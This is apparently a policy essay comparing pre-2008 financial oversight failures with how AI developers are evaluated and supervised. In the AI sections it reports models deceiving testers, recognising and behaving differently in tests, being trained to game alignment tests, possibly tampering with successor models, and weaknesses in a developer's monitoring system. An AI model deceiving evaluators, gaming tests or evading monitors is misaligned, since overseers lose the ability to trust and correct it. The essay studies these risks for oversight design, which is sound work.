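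In this case, the company dropped a commercial product that had failed an internal test, rather than changing the test. Lehman, in a similar position, changed its limit so that it could keep Archstone. The company's decision is evidence against the view that competition always defeats internal safety staff, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to great acclaim only weeks earlier.

OpenAI's delay may have explanations other than good safety management. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny after the summer's incident, and another one might have hurt it more than a late release. The predecessor was still on sale, so customers did not have to go elsewhere. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, whereas refusing a deal like Archstone would have meant losing it for good. And a developer that declines to release a model can still use it internally, where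 an AI system that exceeds its instructions can cause trouble.

Sam Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That could relieve some of the pressure to produce quick profits, but private investors will expect a return too, and Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the same time.

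OpenAI's safety staff therefore had more influence in September than Lehman's risk managers did in 2007, at least over one release. They might not keep that influence if a rival were about to overtake the company, or if the delay looked likely to last a year. The accord the leading developers signed at the White House that month calls for independent board oversight, but Lehman's board received regular reports and Lehman still raised its risk limits. A stronger protection would be to bar anyone responsible for a product's revenue from changing the standard the product must meet.

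## Rating agencies and AI evaluators

The sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the ratings were far too generous. The agencies were supposed to be a stronger check than a firm's own risk managers, whom executives can overrule, because executives have less power over an outside assessor with a reputation to protect. AI developers also choose most of the outsiders who test their models, though so far those outsiders have had less reason to please the developers.

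### Why so much depended on a rating

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a company or security is to default. Securities in the BBB range or above count as investment grade, and anything lower is junk. Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) points out that this single scale let investors with little information compare tens of thousands of securities for free.

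Regulators relied on the same ratings. Many pension funds and money-market funds could hold only investment-grade securities, and banks and insurers needed less capital for highly rated ones. The SEC decided which agencies' ratings counted under these rules. In 2008 three of those agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, had more than 90 per cent of the market.

A high rating was worth having even if it was wrong, and it also made borrowing cheaper for the seller. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told his board in 2007 that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", a remark quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*.

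Investors originally paid for ratings. In the early 1970s, cheap photocopying let them share reports without paying, so the agencies began charging issuers instead. By 2008 Standard & Poor's charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million issue. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007.

The agencies defended themselves by arguing that nobody would pay for ratings that investors had stopped trusting. A former Moody's executive called the firm's track record its "bread and butter". The argument is reasonable, but a bad rating could take years to damage an agency's reputation. Agencies often rated a bond 10 or 20 years before it was due for repayment, so they were paid long before anyone could tell whether the rating was right.

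### Shopping for a grade

Companies selling ordinary bonds had little chance to shop for a rating, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's used published accounts to rate nearly all of these bonds, whether or not the company paid. A CDO had no such accounts, so a bank could prevent an agency from rating one by withholding the details.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how banks obtained ratings for CDOs. Banks had free access to the agencies' software and could usually predict a deal's rating before they asked for one. They then discussed the assumptions with the agency. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

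Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies judge that 74, 78 and 82 per cent of a pool deserves a triple-A rating, and the correct figure is 78. If the bank always hires the most generous agency, investors see only the 82, which is too high even though the agencies are right on average.

Agencies could also lower their standards to keep customers, which economists call catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* tried to distinguish catering from shopping using triple-A tranches of CDOs. Tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than tranches with only one of the two ratings. If shopping were the whole problem, the tranches with both ratings should have been safer, since both agencies had to approve them. The agencies also raised their ratings above what their models supported when a competitor used more lenient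 assumptions.

### Did competition make ratings worse?

Many policymakers expected more competition to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on ratings of companies and their bonds from 1995 to 2006, while Fitch was becoming a serious rival to the two older agencies. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare those industries.

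The older agencies rated companies more generously where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one in five companies had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. Comparing each company only with itself over time lowered the estimate to one in nine.

The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Companies rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less reason to protect that reputation.

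Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were harder to predict, and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no less well in the industries where it had. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the corporate ratings and found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The effect of competition on corporate ratings is uncertain. Becker and Milbourn did not study mortgage securities, in which Fitch had been a major competitor from early on.

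Griffin and Tang have more direct evidence, from one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. In 84 per cent of cases, the agency rated a larger share of the CDO triple-A than its own model supported. The average difference was 12.1 percentage points.

The agency added more triple-A ratings to deals that did badly in the model than to deals that did well. In the worst fifth, the model supported a triple-A rating for 42.6 per cent of the CDO, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4 per cent. In the best fifth, the model supported 85.3 per cent and the agency added almost nothing. The manager's experience and protections such as insurance did not explain the extra amounts.

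The agency had also loosened its definition of triple-A. Until April 2007, more than nine in ten of its triple-A CDO tranches met only its default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard, the tranches would have averaged BBB, and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments later suffered more downgrades, so on the whole the analysts' judgement made the ratings worse. This does not prove that the analysts were dishonest, since they were entitled to use their judgement and a good analyst might improve on a crude model. One analyst said that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it," but the SEC found only a few such embarrassing emails among the more than two million it read.

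The agencies' models also had weaknesses of their own, including their reliance on default rates from a market that was changing.

### Why the default models failed

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, distinguish between hard and soft information about a borrower. Hard information, such as a credit score, is easy to record and pass on to an investor. Soft information is what a loan officer learns from an interview or a careful look at the file, for instance that the borrower may soon lose their job.

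Suppose 100 people have the same credit score and 10 of them would default. A careful loan officer interviews them all and turns away 6 of those 10, so 4 of the remaining 94 default, or about 4 per cent. A statistical model fitted to those loans predicts a 4 per cent default rate for people with this score. If the lender then stops doing interviews, the rate rises to 10 per cent, although the scores have not changed.

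Rajan and colleagues argue that once lenders were selling most of their subprime loans, they earned nothing extra by collecting soft information about borrowers, because investors set prices using hard information such as credit scores. A borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained only 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but almost half by 2006.

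Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. It predicted that about 6 per cent of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 per cent did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits and, in later years, for those with little proof of income. Interviews should matter most for these borrowers. As a check, Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to earlier loans and tested it on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was less common. Its average error was close to zero.

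Falling house prices cannot explain the 2004 result, because prices were still higher two years later, but they did matter for loans made in 2006. Even when fitted to all the earlier years, Rajan and colleagues' model underestimated the default rate on the 2006 loans by 15.1 percentage points. The error fell to 6.1 points when they added the later path of house prices, which no forecaster could have known.

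The models clearly failed, but it is less clear why. Similar models have failed in periods when Wall Street securitised hardly any mortgages, so lenders' loss of interest in soft information probably only partly explains the failure. Still, a statistical rule describes how people behaved before anyone had a reason to satisfy it, and they may behave differently once it determines what they can sell.

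### What changed after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law, required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, which reduced the artificial demand for high grades. It also created an SEC office to examine each agency every year and made agencies disclose more about their methods and past accuracy. Under a separate SEC rule, a bank that hires one agency to rate a structured security must offer the same information to other agencies, which can then publish ratings without being hired, though few have done so.

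Issuers still pay the agencies that rate their securities. In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken that would have had a public board assign an agency to each structured deal. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board.

Stricter oversight may still have helped. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and Standard & Poor's again gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but pressure from regulators seemed to weaken agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

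### Who tests AI models from outside

The best-known outside evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own and how well developers control them. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive people. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded government bodies. According to Mehta, the US government gave CAISI a new remit in 2025 that emphasises standards and innovation, and its tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

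Developers generally decide which private evaluators to admit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. It said the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

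METR has said that it is funded by donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Unlike the rating agencies, it does not lose a fee when it reaches an unwelcome conclusion. Accenture is closer to the rating agencies because it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help clients use Anthropic's models.

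An evaluator can still lose its access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain a company that can expel it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Friendship could make an evaluator more lenient, but the greater risk may be that people who share an office also share assumptions, much as UBS and the rating agencies held the same assumptions about senior tranches.

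Outside evaluators' access varies a great deal. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI at first planned to give it two days on the premises, but later let it return twice to look at more data and run more experiments. Mehta proposes counting an outside tester's hours in full only if the tester can examine the model's internals, and at one-fifth if the tester can only send the model questions. On that scale, 1,000 hours of questions would count for less than 250 hours with full access. The weights are illustrative, but they would make it harder for a developer to advertise long testing that could not have found much.

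Control over publication matters as much as access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any conclusion depended on the missing material, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered, so it could correct the record but came too late to delay those models.

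METR has also criticised OpenAI in public. In October, it reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which OpenAI had let it test (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of its deceptive behaviour, and Anthropic changed the model before release.

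These cases are evidence that evaluators don't always please the developers who choose them, but they may not show what would happen under more pressure. Bank rules rewarded triple-A ratings, whereas no rule gives a developer easier treatment for a good report from METR. If governments made a favourable evaluation a condition of release, the conflict of interest would become serious, because a delay could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars and lenient evaluators would probably find customers quickly.

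### When developers train towards a test

A test of an AI model can lose its value even if the evaluator is independent. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1,000 of 10,000 realistic situations. An evaluator tries 200 of them at random and finds about 20 failures. The developer trains the model until it passes all 20, which also fixes a quarter of the other 980 failures. The model is somewhat safer, with 735 failures left. But if the evaluator repeats the test, it will find no failures, although it would find about 15 in 200 new situations.

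A developer can end up with a misleading safety score without trying to cheat. It might train ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best, much as a bank might pick the best of several ratings. Some of that version's advantage will come from luck or from some feature of the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

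Rajan and colleagues found that credit scores predicted mortgage defaults well as long as lenders also considered information the scores left out. Likewise, a model's behaviour in a test is good evidence about its behaviour elsewhere only while the developer is trying to improve both. The problem is worse for AI because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it, whereas loans default at the same rate whether or not a rating agency assesses them.

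Evaluators can respond by writing new tests and keeping them secret until they have used them. This is expensive, and secrecy makes it harder for others to check the evaluator's work. Publishing each test after using it, and not using it again, would mostly solve the secrecy problem.

### Proposals for more independent evaluators

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, rather than only a verdict. Outside scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had been thorough, and a developer would gain less by hiring a lenient one. Cotra also thinks it is too early to rely on auditors to verify safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. Publishing evidence requires no new law, but developers still decide how much of it evaluators may see and release.

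With pooled funding, an evaluator's income would not depend on any one customer. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use, and the fund would pay the evaluators. Developers could still shop for a lenient evaluator unless a public body assigned evaluators to them, as in Franken's amendment.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that choosing and paying auditors independently works well when combined with checks on their work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories,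 the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The repeated measurements probably mattered a good deal, and they would be harder to arrange for AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Assigning evaluators would work best for tests with clear answers, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack.

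*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. The organisation could require expert testing before release and pay salaries high enough to attract people from the industry. Developers would also lend it safety researchers to help write the audit rules.

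This would prevent any one developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, since all would face the same rules, but developers could still all want those rules to be lenient. The proposal's response to the risk of capture, in which the industry comes to control its own regulator, is that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, which the public cannot see. That response is fair if the independent directors have a majority. If they don't, the members could vote to relax a standard, much as Lehman's executives raised their risk limits.

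Mehta describes another proposal, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which governments would license private regulators to compete for developers' business. Governments would set the results the regulators had to achieve and audit the regulators. Competition might produce better methods, but a developer would have reason to pick whichever regulator was easiest to satisfy. CDO ratings suggest that the audits would have to be strict enough that a regulator would lose more by being lenient than by losing a customer.

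## Supervisors who relied on the firms' own models

Before 2008, bank supervisors based some of their most important rules on the banks' own estimates of risk, and the examiners who worked inside the largest banks were often reluctant to press for changes. Yet supervisors should have been harder to influence than rating agencies, because they did not compete for customers. They could also order a bank to change its practices. AI laws now rely heavily on developers' own risk assessments, and Anthropic has begun to let in evaluators whom it compares with resident bank examiners.

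### Why regulators let banks measure their own risk

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed on a simple capital requirement. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by a fixed risk weight and needed capital worth at least 8 per cent of the total. Most home loans had a weight of 50 per cent and loans to companies 100 per cent.

Banks could easily exploit such a simple rule. A bank had to hold as much capital against a loan to a struggling airline as against a loan to a profitable drug company, but the airline paid more interest. A bank could therefore earn more on the same capital by selling its safest company loans and keeping the riskiest. Banks argued that regulators should use the banks' own models, which could rate the airline as riskier than the drug company.

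The request was reasonable. A large bank had years of records on its borrowers and specialists to analyse them, while supervisors had less data, smaller teams and lower salaries to offer. A model that a bank used to run its own business also seemed more trustworthy than one written to please a regulator, because the bank would lose money if the model was wrong. In 1996 the committee let banks use VaR models to set their capital for trading losses. Its 2004 revision, known as Basel II, let approved banks use their own estimates for ordinary loans as well.

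### What VaR leaves out

One common way to calculate VaR uses the price changes on each of the past 500 trading days. The bank works out how much its current portfolio would lose from each day's changes and ranks the losses. If the fifth-worst loss is $20 million, the bank reports a one-day VaR of about $20 million at 99 per cent, because only about one day in a hundred was worse.

The 1996 rules required banks to calculate a 99 per cent VaR over ten days and multiply it by at least 3 as a safety margin. Supervisors checked each model by counting the days on which the bank lost more than its one-day estimate. An accurate model should produce two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. A bank with ten or more had to use a multiplier of 4.

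This check catches a model that is often wrong, but a bank's worst losses may be too rare to affect it. Suppose a bank insures a $1 billion tranche and has a 0.5 per cent chance of having to pay the whole amount. Its 99 per cent VaR is zero, because the chance of paying is below 1 per cent. If it insures a second, unrelated tranche, the chance of paying on at least one is:

1 − 0.995² = 0.9975%

With two contracts, the chance of a loss is still below 1 per cent, so the VaR stays at zero. A third contract raises the chance to 1.49 per cent, and the VaR jumps to $1 billion. A trader with a VaR limit therefore has a reason to seek positions whose potential losses are enormous but just unlikely enough to be left out of the VaR. The average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases is a better measure here. It is $500 million for the first contract alone.

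VaR also depends on which days are in the data. If prices move half as much as before, VaR halves, and a bank can hold twice as much without exceeding its limit. Markets were unusually calm in the years before 2007, so the estimates were lowest when banks were taking on the most mortgage risk.

### Capital for the same mortgages

At an 8 per cent requirement, $100 of mortgages with a weight of 50 per cent needs:

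$100 × 0.50 × 0.08 = $4

American regulators decided in 2001 that triple-A securities should have a weight of only 20 per cent. If a bank exchanged its mortgages for triple-A securities built from the same kind of loans, it needed:

$100 × 0.20 × 0.08 = $1.60

If either investment earned 40 cents a year after costs, the owners made 10 per cent on their capital by holding the mortgages and 25 per cent by holding the securities.

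A bank could need even less capital if it held the securities for trading and used an internal model. Suppose their price had barely moved in recent years, giving a ten-day VaR of 10 cents per $100. With a multiplier of 3, the requirement would be 30 cents.

| How the bank holds $100 of mortgage risk | Capital needed | Holdings that $4 of capital supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mortgages | $4.00 | $100 |
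| Triple-A securities, fixed weight | $1.60 | $250 |
| Triple-A securities, VaR of 10 cents | $0.30 | $1,333 |

The lower requirement for securities was partly justified, because other investors held the junior tranches and would take the first losses. But it depended on the ratings being right. If a bank lost $2 on $100 of mortgages, it still had half its $4 of capital. If it lost $2 on $100 of the securities, the loss used up the $1.60 of capital it held against them, and its lenders bore the other 40 cents.

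The fixed risk weight did damage even though it involved no internal model. Regulators had let rating agencies judge risk under the fixed weight and banks judge it under internal models, and both had reasons to prefer a low estimate.

### How German banks' estimates compared with reality

Under Basel II, an approved German bank could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and put that estimate into the regulators' capital formula. The formula was closely related to the Gaussian copula that the rating agencies used. For a typical company loan, a bank that estimated 1 per cent needed about $7.40 of capital per $100 lent, and one that estimated 2 per cent needed about $9.20. A bank that reported 1 per cent when the true figure was 2 per cent therefore needed about a fifth less capital.

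Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used individual loan records to compare banks' own risk estimates with what borrowers later did. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a bank could have some loans under its own models while others were still under fixed risk weights. This helps separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the economy or bad management.

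In earlier versions of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based rules also defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, although banks had to hold less capital against them.

An honest mistake could explain part of the gap, because the models relied on data from better years. Two other results make it less likely that this explains the whole gap. Banks charged higher interest on the loans made under their models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. And in the published version, banks that stood to gain more from underreporting did more of it. Behn and colleagues also found that large banks, which gained most from the change, expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted the models.

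The study covers German company loans, and American commercial banks had not yet switched to Basel II when the crisis began, so the study cannot show that internal models caused the losses on American mortgages. But it is good evidence that a firm's estimates tend to become too favourable once they determine how strictly a rule applies to the firm.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the three economists concluded that simpler, more transparent rules would work better. That may be right for company loans, but the 20 per cent weight for anything rated triple-A was already one of the simplest rules.

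### A supervision programme that banks could leave

The SEC regulated the brokerage arms of the big investment banks, but until 2004 it had no clear authority over their parent companies. That year it created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, in which the parent companies volunteered for supervision. The Daily Herald lists the five banks whose books SEC examiners inspected: Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns.

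The banks had a practical reason to volunteer for SEC supervision. According to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*, it let their European operations avoid oversight by the European Union. They could also calculate their capital with internal models.

By late September 2008, two of the programme's five banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman, had failed, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and the other two had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC closed the programme on 26 September. SEC chairman Christopher Cox said in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the banks' freedom to withdraw, which he thought had weakened the programme's authority,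 and the SEC's lack of legal power over them.

Cox had run the SEC for three years and had an interest in blaming the programme's design. The agency's inspector general was harder on the staff who oversaw Bear Stearns, as American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* describes. Staff had noticed warning signs, including the bank's large holdings of mortgage securities, but did not make the bank reduce those holdings. Bear Stearns still met the programme's capital requirement when it collapsed, so the requirement was also inadequate.

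The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought that the SEC could have demanded more capital. Cox was probably right that staff are more cautious with a firm that can leave the programme, but the banks had less freedom than he implied, because leaving would have exposed them to European supervision. Voluntary membership did weaken the SEC's programme. But Citigroup could not opt out of supervision and still needed a government rescue, so there is little reason to think that compulsion alone would have been enough.

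### Why examiners inside the banks did not press them

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners in the offices of the largest banks it supervised, including Citigroup. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the crisis. Dudley assigned eight senior staff to help, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Common Dreams (2014).

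Beim interviewed dozens of New York Fed employees and concluded that its culture was the biggest obstacle to good supervision. PropertyCasualty360 (2014) summarises Beim's findings that the New York Fed had become too deferential to banks, that its examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that the need for internal consensus weakened the examiners' conclusions. A serious problem that an examiner identified might reach the bank months later as a mild suggestion.

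The review also criticised the managers responsible for the relationship with each bank. CU Times (2014) reported that many hesitated to demand changes, which some interviewees attributed to a lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. One supervisor reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Beim had advised the New York Fed once before, in 1997, when he recommended that its examiners spend more time learning about the banks' businesses and monitor the banks continuously instead of relying on one examination at the end of the year. That advice was sensible, but an examiner who sees the same bank staff every day depends on them for documents and explanations, and has to face them the morning after making a complaint.

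The review has limits as evidence. People who explain a disaster afterwards may exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming, and Beim had no comparison group of bolder examiners whose banks did better. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* objects that Beim treated capture as a management problem and put too much faith in regulators' ability to foresee crises. The second objection seems fair, since many people misjudged house prices, but an examiner can insist that a bank correct a known weakness without predicting a crisis.

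The problem also seems to have outlasted the crisis. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded meetings with colleagues and said that the New York Fed dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied it. According to the opening statement at a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), reports from former employees suggested a return to "business as usual".

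### What AI developers must show, and to whom

Nobody supervises AI developers as closely as the New York Fed supervised Citigroup. In late 2026, two laws apply to AI developers, a third is due to take effect in January, and they have voluntary arrangements with the US government.

| Arrangement | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Safety framework, risk report for each model, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Law, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue; signing the code is optional |
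| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model; incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents, and incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US pre-release framework | Early access to the most capable models | The federal government | Voluntary |
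| White House accord | Internal controls and audits | Mainly the company's own board | Voluntary |

The European code lists several dangers that a developer must consider, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. But the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable, which tests to run and what result would count as a warning. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves much of the content to the developer. Both therefore rely largely on the developer's own judgment of risk, as bank supervisors relied on banks' internal models.

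AI regulators have given up more control than bank regulators did under Basel II. A German bank made its own estimate of default risk, but regulators wrote the formula that turned the estimate into a capital requirement. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model mostly applies safeguards it chose itself. Penalties in America may do little to change this. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that.

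The US government has no general law for frontier models. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and signed a new one 17 months later. PPC Land reported in June 2026 that the new order creates a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release. The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days, and the order explicitly does not require licensing.

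The word "voluntary" soon looked doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let Anthropic restore them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

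So the government can stop a release, which is more control than the SEC exercised over Bear Stearns. But developers cannot easily prepare for an unwritten rule, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying it to dangerous models or to companies they dislike. According to The Information, in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

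Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
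- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

Lehman Brothers had some version of every layer, including an outside auditor. The accord adds no government supervisor or new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

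Cox's verdict on voluntary regulation applies more strongly to the accord than to his own programme. Investment banks that left the SEC's programme would have faced European supervisors, whereas an AI company that ignores the accord mainly risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter more than usual, since the Commerce Department has already shown what it can do to a company's products.

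Some developers want Congress to replace these arrangements with a federal law. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes OpenAI's June blueprint for writing recent and pending state laws into a national framework. A company would then have one regulator to satisfy instead of several, but this alone would not make the regulator less dependent on the company's own assessments.

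### Evaluators inside AI companies

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September partly because banking had already tried something similar. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trained its models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives good reasons for wanting evaluators who work inside AI companies. Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development. A model used only inside the company could also cause harm, for example by tampering with its successor. And much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and an outsider cannot learn about these by sending the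 model questions. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea, but the Hugging Face example is hard to dispute.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which passages qualify.

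Those terms improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication. They saw only the company's internal report, but Anthropic removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

METR's first major project under the deeper access was to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August to late October and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true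 figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

An outside check was useful here. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of that report was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

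The public statement was not false, and Anthropic privately thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, Anthropic rounded in the direction that suited it, as German banks did. Only an evaluator who could read the private report could have noticed.

But readers cannot check most of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect secrets that could help competitors. A committee of the British parliament asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off.

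Bank examiners also keep secrets, and before 2008 the public could not read their findings about Citigroup at all, so METR has already told outsiders more than the New York Fed did. The important difference is that bank examiners worked for a government that could legally compel a bank to answer questions and change its behaviour, whereas METR can look only where Anthropic allows it to and its main sanction is to publish.

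Beim's findings suggest that access alone will not be enough, because the New York Fed's examiners had it. Some of their weaknesses seem less likely to recur at METR. Its staff specialise in the systems they examine, so they should have less reason to defer to the company out of inexperience. METR also seems less inclined to hide disagreement behind a consensus. Brinsa notes that it attributed the estimate of a doubling to most, not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment.

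METR has contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and the wording of its questions. Few of the examiners in Beim's review would have put such a judgement in writing, let alone published it.

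The daily closeness that worried Beim's interviewee is harder to avoid. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would help, though developers would worry about evaluators taking secrets to a competitor. A legal right of access would probably help more, because evaluators would no longer need the company's goodwill to do their job.

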